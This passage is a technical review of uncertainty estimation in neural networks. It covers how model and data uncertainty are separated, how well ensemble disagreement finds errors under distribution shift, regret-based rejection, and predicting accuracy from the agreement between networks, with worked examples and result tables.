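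*Uncertainty-Aware Deep Learning for Wildfire Danger Forecasting* (2025) reports a rank correlation of 0.91 between the two estimates for a network that learns a distribution over its weights. The correlation fell as the researchers removed the most uncertain cases step by step, and they conclude that the models have learned to distinguish the two kinds of uncertainty, particularly on harder cases. The drop does not establish this, because removing the most uncertain cases leaves the easier ones, and cutting off one end of a range usually lowers a correlation even if nothing else changes.

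The basic difficulty is that nobody knows the correct model uncertainty for a photograph or a forest. Wizgall, Tirpitz and colleagues (2026), in *A Ground-Truth Framework for Uncertainty Disentanglement with Posterior Risk*, get around this by inventing the labels. They take real tables of data, draw a true function at random from a known distribution and use it to generate noisy numbers. Because they know that distribution, they can work out which functions remain plausible after seeing the training data. They define model uncertainty as the expected extra loss of the trained predictor over all these functions:

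model uncertainty = spread of the plausible true values + (their mean − the prediction)²

If the true value at some input is equally likely to be 2 or 4, the mean is 3 and the spread is 1. A predictor that outputs 5 has a model uncertainty of 1 + 4 = 5. If all the members of an ensemble output roughly 5, the estimate based on their disagreement would be almost zero.

Wizgall and colleagues tested 17 methods on 13 datasets. Most of the methods' estimates followed the spread more closely than the full quantity, so they missed the predictor's bias, as Jiménez and colleagues had argued. The two most accurate methods both use Gaussian processes, which fit smooth functions and become less certain away from the data. Gaussian processes also generated one of the three families of true functions, which may have helped these two methods. All the tasks involve predicting numbers, so the ranking may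 not apply to classifiers.

### Scrambling one class and removing another

*Tracing sources of epistemic uncertainty in deep learning predictions* (Nodet and George, 2026) comes closest to the experiment with the rabbits. Nodet and George randomly split the ten classes of MNIST (handwritten digits) or Fashion-MNIST (pictures of clothing) into two groups and trained a network to tell the groups apart. Before training, they removed one of the original classes and gave random labels to another. In one run, the bags were missing and the trousers had random labels.

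They did not test average entropy and mutual information. Both of their estimates measure how much a prediction would vary if the training data had been different, so both are estimates of model uncertainty. They differ in the noise they assume. The uniform-noise estimate uses one noise level for the whole training set and rises where examples are scarce. The local-noise estimate adds up how far the prediction would move if each training example were left out in turn:

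Σᵢ (prediction − prediction without example i)²

Nodet and George approximate the network by a linear model around its trained weights, so they can compute these changes without retraining.

Suppose a prediction is the average of ten nearby labels, each 0 or 1. If all ten are 1, leaving one out changes nothing, and the local-noise estimate is zero. If five are 0 and five are 1, leaving any one out moves the average by 0.056, and the estimate is 10 × 0.056² = 0.031. The uniform-noise estimate is the same in both cases, and it equals 0.125/10 = 0.0125 if half of the training set is as noisy as the second case and the other half is clean. A high ratio of the local-noise estimate to the uniform-noise estimate should therefore indicate noisy labels.

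After measuring both estimates, Nodet and George either corrected the random labels or added the missing class, then continued training. They recorded which test images went from a wrong prediction to a right one. The table gives the AUROC for finding the images whose predictions each change corrected, averaged over five runs.

| Images to find | Dataset | Uniform-noise estimate | Local-noise estimate | Ratio of the two |
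|---|---|---|---|---|
| Class with random labels | Fashion-MNIST | 0.67 | 0.80 | 0.99 |
| Class with random labels | MNIST | 0.84 | 0.92 | 0.97 |
| Missing class | Fashion-MNIST | 0.69 | 0.68 | 0.58 |
| Missing class | MNIST | 0.80 | 0.79 | 0.69 |
| Corrected by cleaning the labels | Fashion-MNIST | 0.70 | 0.80 | 0.94 |
| Corrected by cleaning the labels | MNIST | 0.83 | 0.89 | 0.91 |
| Corrected by adding the class | Fashion-MNIST | 0.63 | 0.68 | 0.70 |
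| Corrected by adding the class | MNIST | 0.80 | 0.81 | 0.73 |

The ratio finds the class with random labels almost perfectly, and it is nearly as good at finding images that cleaning will help. This is good evidence that an estimate can be used to trace uncertainty to noisy labels and choose the right repair. The results for missing data are much weaker. No score exceeds 0.81, and on Fashion-MNIST the scores for finding the missing class had standard deviations of about 0.2 between runs. Nodet and George also write the ratio for finding classes as the inverse of the ratio for predicting improvements, so it is unclear which version the rows on missing data use.

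Nodet and George advise cleaning the labels when only the local-noise estimate is high and adding data when both estimates are high. The advice to add data is risky. On MNIST, the uniform-noise estimate detected the class with random labels (0.84) slightly better than the missing class (0.80), although Nodet and George describe it as blind to local noise. Many images with noisy labels must therefore also score high on both estimates.

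The two groups make the missing class harder to study because a network that has never seen a bag can still put it in the right group by luck. When it does, there is no error to correct by adding bags to the training data.

### A separate score for each part

If the trouble comes from computing both estimates from one set of class scores, an obvious remedy is to take them from different places. Mukhoti, Kirsch and colleagues (2023) do this in Deep Deterministic Uncertainty, which needs only one network:

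1. Train a classifier with spectral normalisation, which limits how much each layer can stretch its input. The aim is to keep unusual images from landing on the same features as ordinary ones.
2. Collect the features that feed the last layer for all training images, and fit a multivariate bell curve to each class.
3. For a new image, use the negative log of the feature density as the model estimate and the entropy of the softmax output as the data estimate.

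Suppose there are two features. Cats cluster around (−2, 0) and dogs around (2, 0), with a standard deviation of 1 in each direction. The softmax gives 50/50 for both a blurred animal at (0, 0) and a hairless cat at (0, 6), so the data estimate is 1 bit for each. But the hairless cat's negative log density is 6²/2 = 18 nats higher, so its density is much lower. At (5, 6), the softmax is almost certain of "dog", but the low density shows that the image is unusual. Measuring disagreement between members would not reveal this if the members all made the same confident mistake.

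The method does not remove the correlation completely. The blurred animal lies between the clusters, so its negative log density is about 1.3 nats higher than that of a typical cat. The hairless cat's softmax entropy of 1 bit is also wrong as a measure of data uncertainty. A user has to check the density first and ignore the softmax entropy when the density is low.

Density also measures something different from uncertainty about label probabilities. A cat in an odd pose may be far from the training images but still easy to recognise. Kirchhof and colleagues list density as a separate school of thought, in which uncertainty depends on how much training data lies near an input and how quickly uncertainty is assumed to grow with distance. The two estimates are also not on a common scale, so adding them does not give a useful total.

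On ImageNet, Deep Deterministic Uncertainty was the worst method in the benchmark at detecting corrupted images, as the earlier table shows. Mild corruption is a hard test for a density score because it may barely change the features, and the result is weak evidence about how the method handles images of entirely new objects. But the Mahalanobis method uses a similar idea and ranked first, so performance depends heavily on how the idea is implemented. The Mahalanobis method combines several layers and learns how to weight them from examples of corrupted images, whereas Deep Deterministic Uncertainty uses one layer and only ordinary images.

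Mucsányi and colleagues consider the Mahalanobis score and the softmax entropy of an ordinary network the most promising pair. On ImageNet, the rank correlation between the two was only 0.15, and each did reasonably well at its own task. This is the best separation in the benchmark, but it depends on knowing in advance what kind of unfamiliar image to expect. At the two strongest levels of corruption, the Mahalanobis score did worse than a single ordinary network.

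### Calibrating the two parts separately

*JUCAL* keeps the ensemble and adjusts the size of each part. Ordinary temperature scaling divides class scores by one constant, which makes all predictions more or less confident together. That cannot help an ensemble with too much data uncertainty and too little disagreement. JUCAL uses two constants. If fₘ is member m's list of class scores and f̄ is the members' average, the new scores are

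(f̄ + c₂(fₘ − f̄)) / c₁

Raising c₁ makes every member less confident, and raising c₂ moves the members' scores further apart without changing their average. The table shows the effect on two members with scores of 3 and 1 for "cat".

| Constants | New scores | Average entropy (bits) | Mutual information (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| c₁ = 1, c₂ = 1 | 3 and 1 | 0.558 | 0.072 |
| c₁ = 2, c₂ = 1 | 1.5 and 0.5 | 0.821 | 0.035 |
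| c₁ = 1, c₂ = 2 | 4 and 0 | 0.565 | 0.260 |

Doubling c₂ more than triples the mutual information but hardly changes the average entropy. To choose the constants, JUCAL tries a grid of values and keeps the pair that gives the averaged prediction the lowest log loss on validation data. This takes a few minutes on an ordinary processor and doesn't require access to the networks' weights.

The main tests used fine-tuned language models on six text classification tasks, each with the full training set and with a tenth of it. Compared with the best existing calibration methods, JUCAL lowered log loss by up to 15%. It also produced label sets that were up to 20% smaller and still included the right label 99% of the time (99.9% for one dataset). On most of the datasets, five models with JUCAL had a lower log loss than fifty models with ordinary temperature scaling. The paper is labeled a preliminary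 version.

Changing the amount of training data also affected the estimates much as their definitions imply. With ensembles of fifty models, the model estimate was lower for the full training set than for a tenth of it on all six tasks, and with five models it was lower on five of the six. The data estimate showed no consistent trend. This is a better result than on CIFAR-10, where the data estimates fell sharply, but calibration may not be the reason. The language models had already learned a lot from other text, so a tenth of the training set may have been enough to keep their predictions from becoming vague.

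The fitting procedure doesn't check the split between model and data uncertainty either, because log loss on single labels depends only on the averaged prediction. The constants are informative only because the same values have to work for many inputs with different amounts of disagreement. If the validation set contains no hairless cats, the fit can't show whether c₂ is right for them. If all the members agree on a hairless cat, c₂ has no effect, because it multiplies a difference of zero.

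## Whether disagreement finds errors under distribution shift

Rescaling the members' disagreement can change its size, but disagreement helps on new data only if it is high for the right inputs. Which inputs are right depends on whether a researcher wants to detect unfamiliar inputs, wrong predictions, or predictions with high regret, which is a classifier's error beyond that of the best possible classifier on the same input. Papers often test for one of these as a substitute for another.

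Suppose an ensemble classifies 100 photographs as cats or dogs. Eighty are sharp photographs of furry animals, and every member gives the right label a probability of 1. Ten are so blurred that the animal is equally likely to be a cat or a dog, and every member outputs 50/50. Ten show hairless cats, and for each of these, half the members give "cat" a probability of 1 and half give "dog" a probability of 1. The average prediction is 50/50 for both the blurred photographs and the hairless cats. If the system breaks ties at random, it gets about five wrong in each of these groups.

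No classifier could do better than 50% accuracy on the blurred photographs, so the regret there is zero. The best possible classifier would recognise every hairless cat, so the regret there is 50%. Total uncertainty is 1 bit for both groups, but the mutual information score is 0 for the blurred photographs and 1 bit for the hairless cats.

| Test | Total uncertainty | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|
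| AUROC for telling hairless cats from the other photographs | 0.94 | 1.00 |
| AUROC for telling wrong predictions from right ones | 0.94 | 0.72 |
| Average regret after rejecting the ten highest scores | 2.8% | 0% |

Mutual information is better than total uncertainty at detecting the unfamiliar animals and the regret, but it gives the blurred photographs the same score as the safe ones and so misses half of the errors. Distribution shift can add either kind of input. Fog on the lens adds ambiguous photographs, which total uncertainty detects better. A new breed adds photographs on which the members may disagree, but if they agree on the wrong label, neither score helps to find the error.

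An input can also be unfamiliar without being hard. Li, Chen and Yang (2021), in *Estimating Predictive Uncertainty Under Program Data Distribution Shift*, trained a network to predict the name of a piece of Java code from its contents. A network trained on 2013 versions of seven projects was 29.96% accurate on similar code and 29.14% accurate on the 2021 versions. A detector that flagged all the 2021 code would correctly identify the shift but find few extra errors. When they trained on one project and tested on another, accuracy fell from 47% to 20% in the worst case.

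### Risk-coverage curves

In selective prediction, a system can decline to answer some inputs. Coverage is the share of inputs it answers, and selective risk is its average loss on those inputs. A risk-coverage curve plots selective risk against coverage to show how much accuracy improves when the system answers less often.

The error rate on the 100 photographs is 10% at full coverage. Declining 20 of them by total uncertainty reduces it to zero, but declining 20 by mutual information reduces it only to 5.6%. With mutual information, the system declines the ten hairless cats and then has to pick ten more at random from the other 90 photographs, which all score zero. It would have classified most of those correctly.

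The area under the curve averages the risk over all levels of coverage. This area depends on the classifier as well as the score, because an accurate classifier has a low curve in any order. To compare scores, researchers often normalise it:

normalised area = (area − area for the best order) / (area for a random order − area for the best order)

The best order ranks inputs by their true expected loss and has a normalised area of 0. A random order has a normalised area of 1. In the example, total uncertainty has a normalised area of 0 and mutual information has 0.53. On the regret-coverage curve, which replaces loss with regret, mutual information has 0 and total uncertainty has 0.06. The area for total uncertainty is small because it still ranks the hairless cats above the 80 safe photographs.

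### What earlier benchmarks found

In *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019) ran an early large-scale comparison of uncertainty methods under distribution shift. They applied 16 kinds of corruption, such as blur and noise, to CIFAR-10 and ImageNet test images at five strengths. Every method's uncertainty estimates got worse as the corruption grew stronger, and good calibration on clean images did not reliably predict good calibration on corrupted ones. Deep ensembles performed best on most measures, and five networks seemed to be enough. These results support averaging several networks, but they are weaker evidence for measuring disagreement, because accuracy and calibration depend only on the averaged prediction.

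Abe, Buchanan and colleagues (2022) found in *Deep Ensembles Work, But Are They Necessary?* that a single larger network could match an ensemble's accuracy, uncertainty estimates and robustness to shift. Disagreement among the ensemble's members was highly correlated with how much the larger network improved on a small one. Disagreement may therefore mostly mark inputs that are hard for small networks, and a user could handle these inputs better by training a larger network.

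Xia and Bouganis (2022), in *On the Usefulness of Deep Ensemble Diversity for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, tested disagreement more directly. For some sets of unfamiliar images, an ImageNet ensemble's mutual information gave a detection error rate 30% to 40% worse than a single network's entropy. With other scores, ensembles still detected unfamiliar images better than single networks did, which Xia and Bouganis attribute to averaging several detectors that make different mistakes. Averaging a detection score over the members worked better than measuring how much the members differed.

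Later results for mutual information are less negative. Schweighofer and colleagues and Hofman and colleagues both tested it with ImageNet ensembles and found only modest gains.

In *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection in Image Classification*, Jaeger and colleagues (2023) compared how well many confidence scores detect wrong predictions under several kinds of shift. The softmax baseline, which uses the highest probability in a single network's output as its confidence, performed best overall. Mucsányi and colleagues similarly found little difference between most methods and a single network on their ImageNet benchmark.

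The baseline misses confident mistakes. Dadalto, Romanelli and colleagues (2023), in *A Data-Driven Measure of Relative Uncertainty for Misclassification Detection*, try to catch some of them by looking at which labels share the probability. Their score for a prediction p is

Σᵢ Σⱼ d(i, j) pᵢ pⱼ

If d is 1 for every pair of different labels, this is the chance that two labels drawn from p differ. Dadalto and colleagues instead learn d from examples of right and wrong predictions. Suppose that when a network was wrong, it often split probability between "cat" and "dog" but rarely between "cat" and "truck", so the learned d is 1 for cat and dog and 0.2 for cat and truck. An output of 0.9 for "cat" and 0.1 for "dog" then scores 0.18, while an output of 0.9 for "cat" and 0.1 for "truck" scores 0.036, although both have the same entropy.

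This score let through the fewest errors in 11 of 20 experiments on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, with thresholds that accepted 95% of the correct predictions. Its AUROC was similar to that of the simpler scores. The method also needs labelled examples of errors, which a user may not have when the data change.

### Road scenes further and further from training

Most of these studies represent shift with a few fixed test sets. Williams, De Martini and colleagues (2024), in *Mitigating Distributional Shift in Semantic Segmentation via Uncertainty Estimation from Unlabelled Data*, compare three places that look progressively less like the training images. They trained networks on Cityscapes, a collection of labelled street scenes, and had them label every pixel of photographs from London, the New Forest in rural southern England, and the Scottish Highlands. An ordinary network labelled 57% of pixels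 correctly in London, 54% in the New Forest and 39% in the Highlands. Pixels showing something outside the Cityscapes classes, such as a horse or a loch, always counted as errors.

Williams and colleagues repeated the experiment with Berkeley DeepDrive (BDD), a larger and more varied set of driving images. The table gives the AUROC for telling wrongly labelled pixels from correct ones.

| Training images | Score | London | New Forest | Scotland |
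|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cityscapes | Five networks, total uncertainty | 0.630 | 0.645 | 0.629 |
| Cityscapes | Five networks, mutual information | 0.551 | 0.612 | 0.532 |
| Cityscapes | Dropout, mutual information | 0.755 | 0.774 | 0.725 |
| Cityscapes | One network, highest probability | 0.723 | 0.686 | 0.674 |
| BDD | Five networks, total uncertainty | 0.781 | 0.854 | 0.862 |
| BDD | Five networks, mutual information | 0.744 | 0.809 | 0.818 |
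| BDD | Dropout, mutual information | 0.808 | 0.816 | 0.739 |
| BDD | One network, highest probability | 0.825 | 0.819 | 0.810 |

When the ensemble is trained on Cityscapes, its error detection improves from London to the New Forest and then worsens in Scotland. Williams and colleagues suggest that a moderate shift adds the kind of error that disagreement is meant to catch, but that these methods fail beyond some limit. In Scotland, the ensemble's mutual information is barely better than guessing, and using ten networks instead of five does not help (0.527). The networks may be making the same mistakes on scenery absent from their training data.

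The rise and fall is not a general rule. For total uncertainty, both changes are less than 0.02. With BDD training, the ensemble's scores improve all the way to Scotland, although Scotland is still the hardest place to label. Dropout's scores get worse there with either training set. So how far an ensemble's disagreement stays useful seems to depend on both how varied its training images are and how its members differ.

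Whether the ensemble is worth the extra computation also depends on the training set. After training on Cityscapes, a single network's highest probability finds errors better than the ensemble in all three places, but after training on BDD, the ensemble is better in the New Forest and Scotland.

Total uncertainty from the five networks found errors better than their mutual information did in every row of the table and on two further test sets. We would expect this from the example with the blurred animals if many errors come from ambiguous pixels. With dropout, however, mutual information beat total uncertainty in London and the New Forest after training on Cityscapes.

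Williams and colleagues also report the area under the precision-recall curve. For the methods that compare several predictions, it fell by an average of 18% from the New Forest to Scotland, while the AUROC fell by 7%. Part of the larger drop comes from a fall in the share of correctly labelled pixels, not from worse uncertainty scores. Even a random score has a precision-recall area equal to that share.

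Their own method uses unlabelled photographs from the new place:

1. Crop and recolour each photograph in two ways, and have the network label both versions.
2. Measure the share of pixels that get the same label in both.
3. Set a threshold on how closely a pixel's features match the nearest class average, so that the same share of pixels counts as certain.
4. Train the network to label the certain pixels more consistently, then repeat.

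With labelled Cityscapes images and unlabelled local photographs for training, the method's AUROC was 0.895 in London, 0.880 in the New Forest and 0.776 in Scotland. Training first on unlabelled London photographs raised the Scottish figure to 0.859. The comparison with ensembles is uneven, because the ensembles were not trained on images from the new places. When Williams and colleagues replaced the local photographs with more Cityscapes images, the AUROC dropped to 0.793, 0.771 and 0.669. Much of the advantage therefore came from the local photographs. On WildDash, a set of driving images from around the world, the version trained for Scotland scored 0.852, compared with 0.803 for the ensemble's total uncertainty, the best of the established methods.

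### When to decline because of regret

When a network mislabels a pixel, a better network may have been able to avoid the mistake, or it may have been unavoidable. Error detection doesn't distinguish between these cases. Franc and Paplhám (2025), in *Epistemic Reject Option Prediction*, propose a system that declines to predict only when its expected regret exceeds a fixed penalty for declining. It would answer on the blurred photographs despite being wrong half the time, and it would decline on the hairless cats if the penalty is low enough.

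This rule makes sense if declining means asking an expert who sees the same photograph. The expert cannot do better than chance on a blurred animal, so asking would waste money. If a wrong answer does harm that declining would avoid, the system should decline the blurred animals too.

Paplhám, Waegeman and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Epistemic Uncertainty*, combine the two aims. Let A be the loss that the best possible classifier would have on an input, and E the regret, so that the actual expected loss is A + E. Under log loss, A and E are the familiar entropy and KL terms. Someone wants to answer as many inputs as possible while keeping both the average loss and the average regret below set limits. The optimal rule is to answer when

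(1 − λ)A + λE ≤ τ

Here τ is a threshold and λ lies between 1/2 and 1. The proof puts a price on each limit. If a unit of loss costs a and a unit of regret costs b, answering an input is worthwhile when

a(A + E) + bE < 1

Collecting terms gives aA + (a + b)E < 1. Dividing by 2a + b makes the two weights add up to one, and the weight on E is then λ = (a + b)/(2a + b). If only the limit on loss matters, b is zero and λ is 1/2, which gives Chow's 1970 rule for selective prediction. If only the limit on regret matters, a is zero and λ is 1. Data uncertainty never gets more weight than regret, because regret counts towards both limits.

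For example, suppose a network correctly outputs 50/50 for one photograph, so A is 1 bit and E is 0. Another photograph is certainly of a cat, but the network gives "cat" a probability of only 0.55, so A is 0 and E is 0.86 bits. The system should decline the ambiguous photograph first if λ is 1/2, but the clear one first if λ is above about 0.54.

Regret also depends on the loss. If the true probability of "cat" is 0.9 and the network outputs 0.55, the regret is 0.42 bits under log loss. It is zero if only the top label matters, because the network still picks the most probable label.

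The optimal score for detecting unfamiliar inputs is an input's density in the unfamiliar data divided by its density in the ordinary data, which does not involve labels. Paplhám and colleagues show how far this score can differ from regret in a curve-fitting problem where they know the true function. They used the ideal score for each task to pick 20% of the inputs, then measured overlap as the number of inputs picked with both scores divided by the number picked with at least one. The overlap was 0.26 between selective prediction and regret, and at most 0.01 between selective prediction and detecting unfamiliar inputs.

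### Which estimates find regret

Real photographs do not come with known label probabilities, so Paplhám and colleagues used datasets with repeated human labels and treated the share of annotators who chose each label as its true probability. They tested 14 methods on CIFAR-10H, eight specialised image collections on subjects such as plankton and tree species, and a set of faces with votes on each person's age.

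The regret test uses images from the same source as the training data, so it does not measure regret under distribution shift. Measuring that would require several labels for each shifted image. For squared error, two independent labels per image would be enough to estimate the average regret, using the method Johnson and colleagues use to check predictions.

The table shows results for seven of the methods on CIFAR-10H. AUROC measures how well each method tells CIFAR-10 images from CIFAR-100 images. The other columns use log loss, and lower is better. SWAG draws its ensemble members from a Gaussian fitted to weights from late in a single training run. SNGP is one network with an approximate Gaussian process as its last layer.

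| Method | AUROC | Loss, normalised area | Regret, normalised area (model estimate) | Regret, normalised area (data estimate) | Regret, raw area (model estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evidential network | 0.861 | 0.058 | 0.153 | 0.152 | 0.814 |
| SWAG | 0.822 | 0.288 | 0.246 | 0.217 | 0.112 |
| SNGP | 0.816 | 0.481 | 0.370 | 0.338 | 0.122 |
| Deep Deterministic Uncertainty | 0.899 | 0.479 | 0.438 | 0.520 | 0.156 |
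| BatchEnsemble | 0.875 | 0.474 | 0.457 | 0.442 | 0.163 |
| Deep ensemble | 0.902 | 0.495 | 0.478 | 0.450 | 0.136 |
| Monte Carlo dropout (rate 0.1) | 0.834 | 0.573 | 0.540 | 0.501 | 0.197 |

How well a method detects unfamiliar images is an unreliable guide to how well it finds regret. The deep ensemble is the best of the 14 methods at detecting CIFAR-100 images but only eighth at ranking its own regret. Across the methods, the rank correlation between these two tests is 0.18, and it is 0.04 when the unfamiliar images are less similar to CIFAR-10. With only 14 methods, a correlation has to reach about 0.54 to be clearly different from zero, so a modest link is still possible. On the face photographs, the correlations were 0.64 and 0.47.

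The evidential network's score ranks its regret best, but a user would probably not want this network. Its raw area is the worst of the 14 and six times that of the deep ensemble, because its predictions have much more regret. Normalising removes this difference so that the score can be judged separately from the classifier. SWAG has the lowest raw area, although it labels only 90.0% of the images correctly, compared with 95.9% for the deep ensemble.

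The choice of loss changes the ranking too. Under squared error, the evidential network drops to 13th and SWAG comes first. When only the top label counts, Deep Deterministic Uncertainty comes first and the deep ensemble sixth. The top-label loss probably puts ensembles at a disadvantage, because their estimate of model uncertainty under it is so often zero.

For 13 of the 14 methods, the estimate of data uncertainty ranked log-loss regret better than the estimate of model uncertainty did, though sometimes by very little. This is the reverse of what one would expect from the labels "data" and "model". The exception was Deep Deterministic Uncertainty, which takes its two estimates from different sources.

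Overconfidence is a likely reason that a score that finds ambiguity also finds regret. Suppose a network trained on single labels gives "cat" a probability of 0.99 for two photographs. The regret is 0.014 bits for the photograph that all annotators call a cat and 1.12 bits for the one that only 70% do, so the ambiguous photograph has more regret. On CIFAR-10H, the true data uncertainty and the regret had a median rank correlation of 0.87. Paplhám and colleagues point out that a high correlation between a method's two estimates may therefore be correct, whereas Mucsányi and colleagues treat it as a failure to separate the two uncertainties.

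This overlap also explains why the methods ranked almost identically by selective prediction and by regret on CIFAR-10H, with a correlation of 0.96. The agreement can disappear when networks are trained on the share of annotators who chose each class instead of on single labels, because their remaining loss is then mostly data uncertainty. On one set of tree photographs, this change lowered the correlation between the two rankings from 0.98 to 0.25.

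Separate estimates should be most useful on such datasets, since no single score can suit every value of λ. Paplhám and colleagues tested this using the best weighted sum of each method's two estimates. They measured the distance from the optimal trade-off between coverage, loss and regret, on a scale where 0 is optimal and 1 is a random order. On the two datasets where loss and regret differed most clearly, photographs of pigs and of trees, the median distances were 0.40 and 0.28. These were only 4% and 9% smaller than with the better single score, even though they chose the weights on the test images.

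## Predicting accuracy on new data from the rate of disagreement

A hospital that buys a classifier may want to know how often it will be wrong on the hospital's own scans before anyone has labelled them. Unlike selective prediction, estimating this error rate does not require knowing which predictions are wrong. Disagreement on scans the classifier gets right can offset agreement on scans it gets wrong, so the estimate for the whole set can still be accurate.

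### When two networks disagree as often as they err

Jiang, Nagarajan and colleagues (2021), in *Assessing Generalization via Disagreement*, trained pairs of networks with the same architecture and settings and counted how often the two gave different top labels. This disagreement rate was close to the error rate of a single network. The two rates could have differed widely. If each network is wrong on 30% of the images, they could make identical mistakes and never disagree, or make mistakes on entirely different images and disagree on 60%.

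Nakkiran and Bansal reported this in 2020 for networks trained on separate datasets. Jiang and colleagues found that it nearly holds even when both networks train on the same images. The table gives their results for networks trained on 10,000 CIFAR-10 images.

| What differed between the networks | Test error (%) | Disagreement (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Training images and initial weights | 33.6 | 34.8 |
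| Training images only | 34.1 | 35.4 |
| Initial weights only | 33.7 | 30.7 |
| Order of the training images only | 33.5 | 30.2 |

Jiang and colleagues explain the match by the calibration of the networks' votes. Imagine training a very large number of networks to choose between labels A and B, and collecting all the images on which 80% of the networks vote for A. Two networks picked at random disagree on such an image with probability

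0.8 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.32

The votes are calibrated if A is the correct label for 80% of these images. A random network is then wrong if it votes B when A is correct, or A when B is correct, which happens with probability

0.8 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.32

The two results are equal because the correct labels are split between A and B in the same proportions as the votes. On average, a vote therefore differs from the correct label as often as it differs from another vote. If this holds at every level of support for A, the expected disagreement equals the expected error over the whole dataset.

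Now suppose A is correct for only half of the images on which 80% of the networks vote for it. The networks still disagree 32% of the time, but the error is 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 50%.

The result is about the error of one randomly chosen network. If the votes are calibrated, a system that followed the majority in this example would be wrong only 20% of the time.

### The calibration condition

Kirsch and Gal (2022), in *A Note on "Assessing Generalization of SGD via Disagreement"*, object that the result follows almost entirely from the calibration condition. The expected disagreement is the error rate implied by the ensemble's own probabilities, so the result is essentially that a calibrated ensemble predicts its own error correctly. The same is true of a single calibrated network if it draws its labels at random from its softmax probabilities.

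The condition is also circular in practice, because checking calibration on new data requires labels, and anyone with labels can count the errors directly. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge this problem.

Kirsch and Gal tested the condition with 25 Wide ResNets trained on CIFAR-10. They used the CIFAR-10 test images and CINIC-10, which adds shrunken ImageNet photographs of the same ten classes. On both sets, calibration got worse as they included images on which the models disagreed more, and it was worse overall on CINIC-10. The condition is therefore least reliable when the models disagree often or the data differ from the training set, which is also when users most need the estimate.

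However, the gap between disagreement and error levelled off, and the error rose almost linearly with the disagreement. Kirsch and Gal conclude that the calibration measures do not explain this regularity. One possible reason is that miscalibration in opposite directions cancels out. Suppose that on half the images, 80% of networks vote for A, which is correct 60% of the time. On the other half, 70% vote for A, which is always correct. The disagreement rates are 32% and 42%, and the error rates are 44% and 30%. Disagreement and error therefore both average 37%, although the votes are poorly calibrated on each half.

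Disagreement between networks' votes underestimates error on ambiguous images, because a vote doesn't show how uncertain the network was. If 70% of handwritten digits with a certain shape are 4s, every well-trained network should choose 4, so the networks never disagree but are wrong 30% of the time. If each network instead drew its label at random from its predicted probabilities, disagreement and error would both be 42%, which is higher than the 30% error rate of always choosing 4.

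Jiang and colleagues also tried the method under distribution shift, using photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches of the same seven classes. They trained networks on one style and tested them on each of the others. For networks pretrained on ImageNet, disagreement roughly matched error on nine of the twelve combinations. It did not match when networks trained on photographs were tested on cartoons or sketches, or when networks trained on sketches were tested on photographs. Without labels, a user could not have directly told which three combinations had failed.

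### Agreement-on-the-line

*Agreement-on-the-Line* (Baek, Jiang and colleagues, 2022) drops the requirement that disagreement equal error. It builds on work by Miller and colleagues, who plotted many models' accuracy on familiar data against their accuracy on shifted data. For many shifts, the points lie close to a straight line. This line can be used to predict a model's accuracy on the shifted data from its accuracy on the familiar data, but fitting it requires labels for the shifted data.

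Baek and colleagues made a second plot, in which each point is a pair of networks. The horizontal axis shows how often the two agree on familiar data, and the vertical axis shows how often they agree on the new data. Measuring agreement requires no labels. Whenever the accuracy points lay close to a line, the agreement points did too, and the two lines nearly coincided.

Both plots use a probit scale, which makes the lines straighter. The probit converts a share into the point on a bell curve with that share of the area below it, measured in standard deviations above the mean. For example, 50% becomes 0 and 95% becomes 1.645. The table gives the slope of each line and its R², the share of the variation that the line explains.

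| Familiar data → new data | Accuracy: slope, R² | Agreement: slope, R² |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 → CIFAR-10.1 (newly collected images) | 0.842, 0.999 | 0.857, 0.997 |
| CIFAR-10 → CIFAR-10.2 (newly collected images) | 0.768, 0.999 | 0.839, 0.996 |
| CIFAR-10 → the same images with fog | 0.834, 0.995 | 0.870, 0.996 |
| Satellite images → other years and regions | 0.952, 0.998 | 0.954, 0.995 |
| Tissue scans → another hospital (Camelyon17) | 0.373, 0.263 | 0.381, 0.226 |
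| Wildlife cameras → other locations (iWildCam) | 0.700, 0.738 | 0.411, 0.424 |

On the last two shifts, neither set of points follows a line closely. A user can therefore treat scattered agreement points as a sign that the method is unreliable, without needing any labels.

No one has proved that the lines have to match. If vote calibration held on both datasets, agreement between networks from one training procedure would equal their accuracy on each, which would explain the match for those networks. But Baek and colleagues also found matching lines for pairs with different architectures, whose agreement does not equal their accuracy. The match seems to be specific to neural networks. For logistic regression, random forests and several other kinds of model, agreement often followed a line, but generally not the same line as accuracy.

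The simplest estimate takes three steps:

1. Fit a line to the agreement points, giving a slope a and an intercept b.
2. Measure a network's accuracy on labelled familiar data and convert it to a probit.
3. Multiply by a, add b and convert the result back to a percentage.

For the foggy images, the agreement line has a slope of 0.870 and an intercept of −0.239. For a network with 95% accuracy on clear images, the line predicts 0.870 × 1.645 − 0.239 = 1.192, which corresponds to 88.3% accuracy on the foggy images. The accuracy line, which requires labels, gives 87.4%.

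A more accurate version also uses how often the network of interest agrees with each of the others on the new data. Write g for the probit. For any two networks,

average g(new accuracy) = g(new agreement) + a × [average g(old accuracy) − g(old agreement)]

Suppose two networks are each 95% accurate on familiar data and agree on 94% of it, but agree on only 87% of the new data. With a slope of 0.870, the right side of the equation is 1.126 + 0.870 × (1.645 − 1.555) = 1.204, which corresponds to an accuracy of about 88.6%. Each pair of networks gives one such equation, and with at least three networks, the equations can be solved to estimate each network's accuracy on the new data.

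The next table compares the average error of this version, in percentage points, with that of two alternatives. Raw agreement uses the agreement rate as the estimate of accuracy. Thresholded confidence sets a confidence threshold so that the share of familiar images above it equals the model's accuracy on those images, then uses the share of new images above it as the estimate.

| New data | Agreement line | Thresholded confidence | Raw agreement |
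|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10.1 | 1.11 | 1.21 | 5.98 |
| CIFAR-10.2 | 3.93 | 4.35 | 5.42 |
| ImageNetV2 (newly collected images) | 2.06 | 1.14 | 6.70 |
| CIFAR-10 with fog | 1.45 | 1.78 | 3.47 |
| Satellite images | 1.30 | 1.53 | 8.99 |
| Camelyon17 | 5.47 | 11.93 | 6.79 |
| iWildCam | 4.95 | 12.12 | 7.35 |

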